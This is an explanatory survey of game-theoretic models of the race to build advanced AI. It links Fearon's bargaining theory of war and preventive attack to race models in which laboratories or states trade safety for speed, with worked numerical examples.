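# War and preventive attack in formal models of the AI race

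## War as failed bargaining, and what a race model is

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The rivals may be companies or states. Researchers write small mathematical models of such races, mostly to find out when rivals would cut corners on safety to win. In the early models, players could not fight, so one that fell behind could only speed up or accept defeat. Some later models also allow that player to attack.

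The option to attack matters most when the rivals are states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war, being overtaken, and losing control of the AI as the three dangers of a race between the United States and China. Adding war to a race model requires two bodies of theory that developed separately: political scientists' account of war as a failure of bargaining, and economists' account of races for a prize.

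### The puzzle and the bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard statement of the bargaining account. Wars are costly, yet they recur. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether leaders who properly weigh the costs and risks for the whole state could still end up fighting.

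Fearon argued that whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from agreeing. Many scholars had thought it enough that rational leaders expect to gain more than they lose by fighting, but that leaves out the possibility of a negotiated settlement.

Suppose states A and B dispute a stretch of territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.8, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B. A prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 0.7. B prefers any that gives it more than 0.1, and so gives A less than 0.9. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. These divisions are the bargaining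 range.

In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, which doesn't depend on p. If A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the range moves to 0.4 to 0.6 and stays as wide. Weakness alone therefore gets a state a worse deal but doesn't cause a war. The costs are relative to the stake, however, so a state that cares enormously about the outcome has a small c even if the fighting does it great damage, and a small c narrows the range.

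The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very demanding: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side likes to gamble for its own sake (he allows Hitler as a possible exception), and the two sides can split the stake as finely as they like.

### Why rational states may still fight

Private information is something one player knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own at 0.5. A will not accept less than 0.7 and B will not accept less than 0.4, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to share. Two fully rational leaders with the same evidence ought to reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must come from private information.

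That explanation is incomplete, since both states would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that each also has a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by looking strong, and a strong one may have to hide its strength in order to use it. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how good its own reformed army was. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about that army, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it.

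War can also start when the two sides agree on the odds of winning but one misjudges the other's willingness to fight. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.8, but A is unsure what war would cost B. The cost is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.02 with probability 0.2. If A demands 0.82, B gives way in either case. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 four times in five and a war worth 0.7 the fifth time, which averages 0.86. A rational A therefore demands 0.9 and runs a one-in-five risk of war. Asking B about its costs does not help, because B would claim the low figure either way. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, do carry information, but often because they create a real danger of war.

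Rendall and colleagues apply this argument to AI. Nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, tests of them are imprecise, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. What a state knows about its own unreleased systems, or about its own hidden break-in, is private information in the strict sense, so it fits Fearon's mechanism better than imprecise tests that both sides can read. Such tests should leave two rational states equally unsure, with no disagreement between them. There is also a historical reason for caution, because Fearon's theory implies that leaders should lower their estimate of winning when an opponent stands firm, but he knew of no clear case in which they did, though they routinely revised their view of the opponent's resolve.

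A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and no authority can enforce it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

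States are in this position when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.9 if it attacks first and 0.6 if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A now needs a share of at least 0.8 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.3, so no division keeps both from attacking. This happens whenever the gain in A's odds from going first (here 0.3) exceeds the combined costs (here 0.2). Fearon doubted that this problem alone had ever caused a war, even in July 1914. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable divisions and so make every other obstacle to agreement worse.

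Fearon gave more weight to commitment problems that come from a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose A is growing stronger. Next year it will be able to demand more, and it cannot bind itself today not to. If the shift is large enough relative to the cost of war, B may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 saw Russia's growing army this way. A stronger Russia would have pressed harder in the Balkans whether or not it wanted conquest, and Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon claimed only that the fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

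A related problem arises when the object in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more. An agreement over advanced AI could face the same problem, because a state that lets its rival pull ahead also weakens its own bargaining position in the next negotiation.

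What could prevent the war depends on whether its cause is private information or a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws this distinction for the case where American AI yields a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. If other states fear this only because they cannot see what the United States intends, full information would remove the danger. But if the United States would gain by breaking its word once it held such a lead, better information would not help, and prevention would require changing what it would gain or what it could do.

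Fearon allowed a third reason for war, indivisible stakes. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example, so perhaps no available outcome falls between 0.7 and 0.9. He gave this reason less weight because most disputes have many parts, and because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. When they fail to, he argued, the obstacle is usually domestic politics or some other factor, not the stakes themselves. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. This is plausible because both sides would do better with a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.8 than with war, but whoever loses the lottery can still fight. Indivisibility matters for AI because a winner-take-all race looks, at first, like an especially clear case of it.

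*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines which crises become wars. A model built on his theory can show the conditions under which war becomes possible for rational states, but it cannot forecast the year a war will start.

### What a race model is

A race model is a game in which rivals choose how fast and how safely to develop a technology that rewards whoever gets it first. The leader is the player who is ahead, and the laggard is the player who is behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces these models back to economists' models of patent races from around 1980. Models of the AI race add the risk of a disaster, which rises when players rush. The first of them described a race between laboratories.

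The models differ in what the players choose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every date how fast to develop, anywhere from a full pause to a full race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the players choose when to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide whether to use a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks.

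*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a moratorium and a race. If both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A large lead in a predictable technology makes the leader almost certain to win, while a lead of zero gives even odds. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by e^B, where B is the safety it gives up divided by σ. The paper puts the safety level of a racing country at 0.85 out of 1, so it gives up 0.15. With illustrative values of 0.15 for both Δ and σ, the leader wins 73% of the time if both pause, 88% if it races alone, and 50% if it pauses while the laggard races. When the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The model does not give the laggard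 the option to attack.

Solving such a game means finding an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If each of two countries would do worse by pausing while the other raced, then both racing is an equilibrium, even if both would prefer that everyone paused. Equilibria are the patterns of behaviour that would sustain themselves under the assumed payoffs, and changing an assumption can change them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms each favour pacing over racing.

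An equilibrium is not necessarily good for anyone, and where a game has several, the analysis may not show which to expect. The equilibria also depend entirely on the moves and payoffs that the modeller chose. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a race to AGI, because in Tan's model the catastrophe harms both players whoever deploys, so a player expects the same harm from deploying as from waiting. As Tan reports, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached nearly the opposite result: mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with people's) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it and take the rival's acceleration for granted. Both results can be mathematically correct, and which one applies to Washington and Beijing depends on whether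 the two can still choose to cooperate before a race or are already in one.

### Preventive attack and preemption

A preventive attack is made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemption is moving before a rival's expected move, and in security studies that move is an attack. *Striking First* (Nichols 2009) defines preemptive war as attacking an enemy who is clearly about to strike, and preventive war as striking a potential enemy early, while circumstances are favourable or the threat is still only possible. In Fearon's theory, preemption corresponds to the commitment problem that arises from the advantage of striking first, and prevention to the one that arises from a shift in power.

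The literature on races uses "preemption" in another sense. In Tan's "preemption game", to preempt means to deploy AGI before the rival does. The game includes no attacks, so a paper with "preemption" in its title may contain no war. A state preempts in Tan's sense if, for example, it releases an unready system because its rival is about to release one. Bombing the rival's data centres two years earlier would be a preventive attack, although a newspaper might well call it preemptive.

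The laggard's payoff connects the two bodies of theory. Tan sets the payoff of coming second at about zero, which leaves the leader with the whole stake. In the example of A and B, that division lies outside the bargaining range, which ended at 0.9. A laggard with a one-in-five chance of winning a war and a cost of 0.1 would expect to get 0.1 from fighting, which is more than it gets from coming second. A leader that foresees this may offer a share, slow down, hide its progress or hurry to finish before the attack, and a model without war can't be used to predict which.

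## Starting point: the race between laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Many later models of the AI race start from this one. Models that include war keep much of its structure and change a few of its rules.

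### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability it cannot change, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3.

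The winner's AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the less capable team wins and runs a 70% risk of disaster, which the loser's greater care does not reduce.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

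The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If µ is 0.1, a team can close any capability gap by giving up a little over a tenth of the safety scale. If µ is 5, a team that is more than 1 behind in capability cannot beat even the most careful rival.

### Solving the race for two teams

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the first case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would produce it.

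In equilibrium both teams choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, the chance that its rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains the team se, and its expected gain is about seε/µ. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects cancel when s = µ/(2e). If µ/(2e) exceeds 1, both teams choose full safety.

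With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could then do better by cutting its safety a little. With e = 0.5, neither team gains by cutting safety, so both choose full safety.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. A more capable team chooses more safety and still wins, so most of the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

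With full information, only the leader's lead Δ matters. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, because a higher one would prompt the laggard to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster.

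### Rivals, enmity and information

For µ = 1, the general formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The danger also falls as capability matters more, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. When capability hardly matters (µ near 0), the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

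Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team among five wins only one time in five, so its own lower safety seldom harms it, yet it gains as much from lowering safety as it would with two teams. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

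Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and µ. When µ is large, two teams that know only their own capability take risks only if both are weak. This happens less often than the close race that makes a fully informed leader take risks. When enmity and µ are both low, full information can be the safer of the two, as in the table.

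This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close can cut corners on safety, but it cannot slow down and see whether the rival does the same. Later models, with different assumptions about what players know and when they act, give different results about the effects of information.

### Other versions of the same race

In the 2013 model, teams pay nothing for capability. Economists have also modeled the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. If each team spends as much as it can without expecting a loss, the team with the best prospects for its money can outspend weaker teams, so they stay out. Adding a smaller prize for partial success raises spending.

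Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used an evolutionary model in which teams copy whatever strategy earns more. They worked out when safe behaviour is best for the teams as a group and when evolution favours it. There is a case for regulation where the group would do better with safety but evolution favours recklessness. They also compared disasters that hurt only the team responsible with disasters that hurt everyone.

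*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company race from Domingos and Han in which a company moves 1 step in a round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it cuts corners. After a hidden number of rounds, the company in front wins the prize, but it may suffer a setback if it has cut corners. In any single round, cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so a company has no reason to fear its rival's recklessness. This assumption fits a product that fails after launch better than a disaster that also kills the winner's competitors.

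### What keeps war out

Four assumptions rule out fighting in the 2013 model: no player can interfere with a rival's project, the loser's payoff is fixed, the game ends once someone wins, and there is no bargaining. Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend for firms in one country than for states.

In the model of a race between laboratories, a team can lower its own safety but cannot damage a rival's work. This is a fair simplification for firms under one legal order. They may steal secrets or hire away each other's engineers, but a company that bombed a competitor's data centre would face the police. The simplification fits two great powers less well, because no police force has the same authority over them.

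In the model, the loser gets 1 − e after a rival's safe victory, whatever it does. A real firm could copy the winner, license the technology or sell itself, but the courts would stop it from seizing the winner's profits by force. It is therefore reasonable to leave out what a firm could gain by fighting. It is not reasonable to leave this out for a state, especially at e = 1, where losing the race is worth nothing, much as in Tan's model.

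Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the game ends once one team wins because the first AI would be powerful enough to decide the outcome, a reason that has little to do with law. For firms this is doubtful unless AI is that powerful, because a company that launches a new product first normally has to compete again the following year. The assumption also means that the race doesn't unfold over time. Teams may know who is ahead, but the lead doesn't grow, so there is no power shift and no reason for a preventive attack.

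Teams in the model also cannot share the prize, pay each other to slow down or sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues recommended agreements that would move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, but as advice to people outside the game. The absence of bargaining is the least realistic of the four assumptions for firms, which bargain constantly and can ask a court to enforce a contract, although competition law forbids some deals between rivals. Leaving bargaining out therefore makes a race between firms look harder to stop than it may be. The omission is more serious for states, because in Fearon's theory war occurs when bargaining fails.

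### Models between firms in 2026

Economists are still building models of races between firms, and the newer ones again let firms act over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that firms in the earlier model choose only once, so it leaves out what they can observe and how they might coordinate over time. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

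If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the hazard matches the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by continuing while its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In an example where the firms compete for shares of a prize, this limit is a technology level of about 3.5 under the paper's illustrative values. A firm whose rival had never left the start would stop at about 1.9.

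The limit can disappear if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, because stopping first then means falling behind while the danger continues. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust makes this worse. In another example, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is an irrational type that never stops. With an average delay of two units of time, their formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9%. If each puts it at 50%, two rational firms race forever with probability at most 4%. These figures are low partly because the technology in the example is so dangerous that each firm would gain by stopping immediately if the other did too.

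Faster news doesn't always help when firms distrust each other, because it also gives each firm more reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after both firms stop. With such a danger, higher risk makes the race longer, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to protect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold rises steadily, and there is no danger until the more advanced firm passes it. Both firms can keep pace with the threshold or race past it. Suppose the threshold rises at half a firm's top speed, and the logarithm of a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own progress and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. Log profits then grow by 0.5 more per unit of time when both firms race than when both keep pace with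 the threshold. A firm that slows down while its rival races reduces its own log profit growth by 1. If the hazard from racing, suitably averaged, is below 0.5, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. If it is above 1, universal racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down even against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, both lasting restraint and universal racing are equilibria.

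At a hazard of 0.9, for example, both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small loss is enough to keep the race going if each firm expects the other to race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up. A firm that keeps new systems internal for a time before release can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. When safety advances at half speed, each month of secrecy allows a lead worth half a month of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazards, pacing may therefore survive only if the delay before release is short. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working within the firms could help rivals learn of new capabilities sooner. Information supports restraint here because it lets firms respond to a rival that speeds up.

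Neither of these models contains an attack. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm chooses only when to stop, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it chooses only its speed. The later paper mentions threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, but only in its review of other people's proposals for cooperation between the United States and China. Both papers suggest that their results may also apply to those two countries. That is doubtful for a country that has fallen behind. Both firms in the models have the same top speed, so a laggard can never catch a leader that refuses to slow down. Its strongest allowed response is to keep racing, whereas a state in that position could also consider attacking the leader's data centres.

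## Putting states in place of laboratories

From about 2021, political scientists adapted models of the race between laboratories by making states the players. Robert Trager co-wrote two of the earliest. Both keep the trade-off between safety and speed from the 2013 model. One lets the states' knowledge grow over time, and the other adds luck and varies what each state knows about its rival. In both, a state that falls behind can take more risks, but it cannot attack its rival's project.

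The idea that states race for better weapons, not only for more of them, is older. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, pointed out that a major innovation in weapons can dramatically change the distribution of power. Koubi's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons and left the United States dominant. Given such stakes, Koubi was not surprised that rivalry between superpowers often becomes a race for technological superiority.

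### A race with three levels of knowledge

Stafford and colleagues presented their model of early deployment in 2021, and they marked their November 2022 draft as preliminary. In the model, two states compete to be the first to deploy the technology successfully, which gives the winner a military or political advantage.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, each state either waits or deploys. A full deployment uses the most capable version the state knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy cautiously, with a less capable version that it understands better. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the game continues. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Once either state reaches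 level 3, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so the race ends safely.

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, or the order is random if the versions are equally capable. The other state goes only if the first attempt achieves nothing.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are the payoffs of the 2013 race, each lowered by 1. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If the race never ends, each state gets a payoff between −e and 0.

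In one of the draft's examples, a state below level 3 has a 25% chance of moving up in each period. Suppose a full deployment carries a 15% risk of disaster. A leader at level 2 that deploys fully then wins 80% of the time and achieves nothing 5% of the time. If it deploys cautiously, it wins only 45% of the time, but the risk of disaster falls to 5%. A laggard at level 1 can only deploy fully, and it wins 35% of the time with the same 15% risk of disaster.

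### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues found that making a full deployment safer often does not make the race safer, because states are then tempted to use the technology sooner. The table shows the equilibria when the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The total risk is the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster.

| Enmity | Disaster risk of a full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk |
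|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | below 17% | full | full | full | up to 18% |
| 0.3 | 17% to 20% | cautious | waits | full | 9% to 10% |
| 0.3 | above 20% | waits | waits | cautious | 4% |
| 0.6 | below 31% | full | full | full | up to 33% |
| 0.6 | 31% to 34% | cautious | waits | full | 11% to 12% |
| 0.6 | above 34% | cautious | waits | cautious | 8% |

The draft gives the thresholds of about 17% and 20% for an enmity of 0.3. For an enmity of 0.6, it reports only that the peak is higher and comes at a higher deployment risk. The other numbers in the table come from solving the model with the same values.

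Below the 17% threshold, the laggard's odds are good enough for it to deploy at once. The leader then deploys fully as well, because a cautious version would give it only an even chance of going first. Above 17%, the laggard prefers to wait, so the leader can be cautious. Above 20%, two states level in the race would also be cautious. The leader then loses less if the laggard catches up, so it can wait too and hope to master the technology first.

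Now suppose that safety research cuts the disaster risk of a full deployment from 22% to 16%. At an enmity of 0.3, the total risk rises from 4% to 17%, because both states now deploy fully at once. Further research lowers the total, but only to about 5% in this example, even when full deployment is as safe as possible. At an enmity of 0.6, the cut from 22% to 16% lowers the total risk from about 24% to 17%, because both states deploy fully with or without it. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between less hostile states, because they were holding back before the research. However, higher enmity never lowers the total risk.

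This effect is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues suggest it could arise with fully autonomous weapons, which they say the major powers have so far not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to field them while the danger was still large. They suggest that safety researchers might sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or might work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. They don't argue that safety research is generally harmful.

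There are two reasons to treat the advice carefully. First, where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest. At an enmity of 0.3 and a deployment risk above 20%, full deployment by tied states is also an equilibrium. If each state expects this of the other, the total risk stays near 10% instead of falling to 4%. Second, states in the model know the exact risk of disaster, which no government knows for advanced AI. A real government would be tempted to deploy by a fall in the risk it perceives, which can happen even if safety hasn't improved.

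### When a laggard gambles

In the 2013 model with full information, the danger was greatest when the two teams were close. But Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. A laggard that catches up can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so it no longer has to gamble.

Suppose progress is very slow, with a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up, it can deploy cautiously, with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. These values are within the range that Stafford and colleagues studied. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys at once, because it will probably lose if it waits, and losing is almost as bad as a disaster. The total risk of disaster is then about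 41%, compared with 7% if the laggard had already caught up.

At an enmity of 0.15, the order reverses. Both states wait while one is ahead and start to deploy, cautiously, only if the laggard catches up. The total risk is about 3% with a gap and 7% without one. Below an enmity of about 0.14, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and the total risk is zero.

The laggard needs both a motive to deploy and a chance of success, so it waits if its best available version is unlikely to work, however much it hates to lose. A very weak laggard is therefore less dangerous than one that is somewhat behind, and it may become more dangerous as it starts to catch up. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries might in theory make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against reading this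 as general advice, and think that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may work better.

Helping the leader pull ahead is safe in this model because a laggard with no hope of winning can only wait. If the laggard could attack, a larger lead might give it a stronger reason to do so.

### Adding luck and secrecy

In the draft, each state sees exactly how far the other has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unlikely, since the atomic bomb project of the Second World War and the Soviet biological weapons programme ran in great secrecy. They took the 2013 race model, limited it to two states and added luck.

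States draw their capabilities (up to a maximum µ) and choose their safety levels s as in 2013, for the same payoffs. But the state with the better performance, k, which is capability minus safety level, no longer wins for certain. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The parameter m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose one state's performance is 0.3 and the other's is 0.2. The better state wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 race.

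Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search among many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. In their model, states are careful when decisiveness is low, because cutting corners on safety only slightly improves their odds of winning.

If two states know they are equally capable and one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Turning a loss into a win is worth se, so the expected gain is mεse/4. The lost safety reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/(me), and if this exceeds 1, both states choose full safety. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 89% when m is 20, 78% when m is 10, 56% when m is 5, and zero when m is below about 2.2.

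### Is it safer to know the rival's strength?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions: states know nobody's capability, not even their own; each state knows only its own (private information); or each state knows its own and its rivals' (public information). Public information could come from open demonstrations, such as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or from spying so effective that no state can keep secrets.

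Public information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous when states are close, because they cut corners to win, and safer when they are far apart. With a capability gap of 0.9, an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 5, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.99 and wins about 79% of the time. The laggard chooses only 0.35 but wins much less often, so the total risk is about 15%, compared with 56% for two equally capable states.

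The main numerical comparison uses an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. When luck plays no part, the formulas of the 2013 model give a 20% risk of disaster if states know nothing and 49% under either private or public information. When luck does play a part, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. They conclude that openness reduces risk except in highly decisive races. As in the 2013 model, states that know nothing, even about themselves, are always at least as safe as states with private information.

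In the 2013 model, public information was more dangerous when enmity was high, but that model assumed that the better performer always wins. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the difference comes from how quickly states respond when luck enters the race. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where even a little luck greatly weakens the reason to cut corners. Under private information, a weak state gambles because it is probably behind, without knowing by how much. The typical gap between winner and loser is wide, so a little luck hardly changes anyone's odds, and states become careful more slowly as m falls than they do under public information.

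However, the formula for private information fails a simple test. When µ is close to zero, every state has essentially the same capability and nothing to hide, so all three conditions should lead to the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, the article's equations for no information and for public information both give 2/m, but its formula for private information gives about 1.39/m, which makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is. The formula is correct when there is no luck, but the comparison at moderate decisiveness depends on the formula too. Solving the private case directly for an m of 5, with the same enmity and µ as above, gives a total risk of roughly 30%, compared with roughly 40% under public information, which reverses the published ranking at that point.

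The claim that openness usually makes a race safer therefore needs to be checked before a government relies on it. The findings about equally capable states do not depend on the faulty formula. Between such states, public information is very dangerous in a decisive race and much less dangerous in a race where luck matters more.

### Risky tests and different governments

In the basic model, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. But real projects run tests along the way, and a loser's test can also go wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. When states know nothing about capabilities and there is no luck, the risk under their formula is 56% if both states' safety counts equally and 20% if only the winner's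 does (again with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44).

They also separate two sources of enmity. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners over a slightly better fighter jet. With advanced AI, both sources could be present at once, and better relations would reduce only the first.

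Another extension lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind more, since they tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. A democracy is still less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners itself.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases, two of which involve a wide gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a dangerous race under private information, which real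 proof of Soviet capabilities might have prevented. Their case of a wide and public gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not because everyone could see they were too far behind to win a race.

The other two cases involve a narrow gap. The United States learned that it was slightly behind when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and it rushed its own into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and assembled its first in 1979 without setting off a race.

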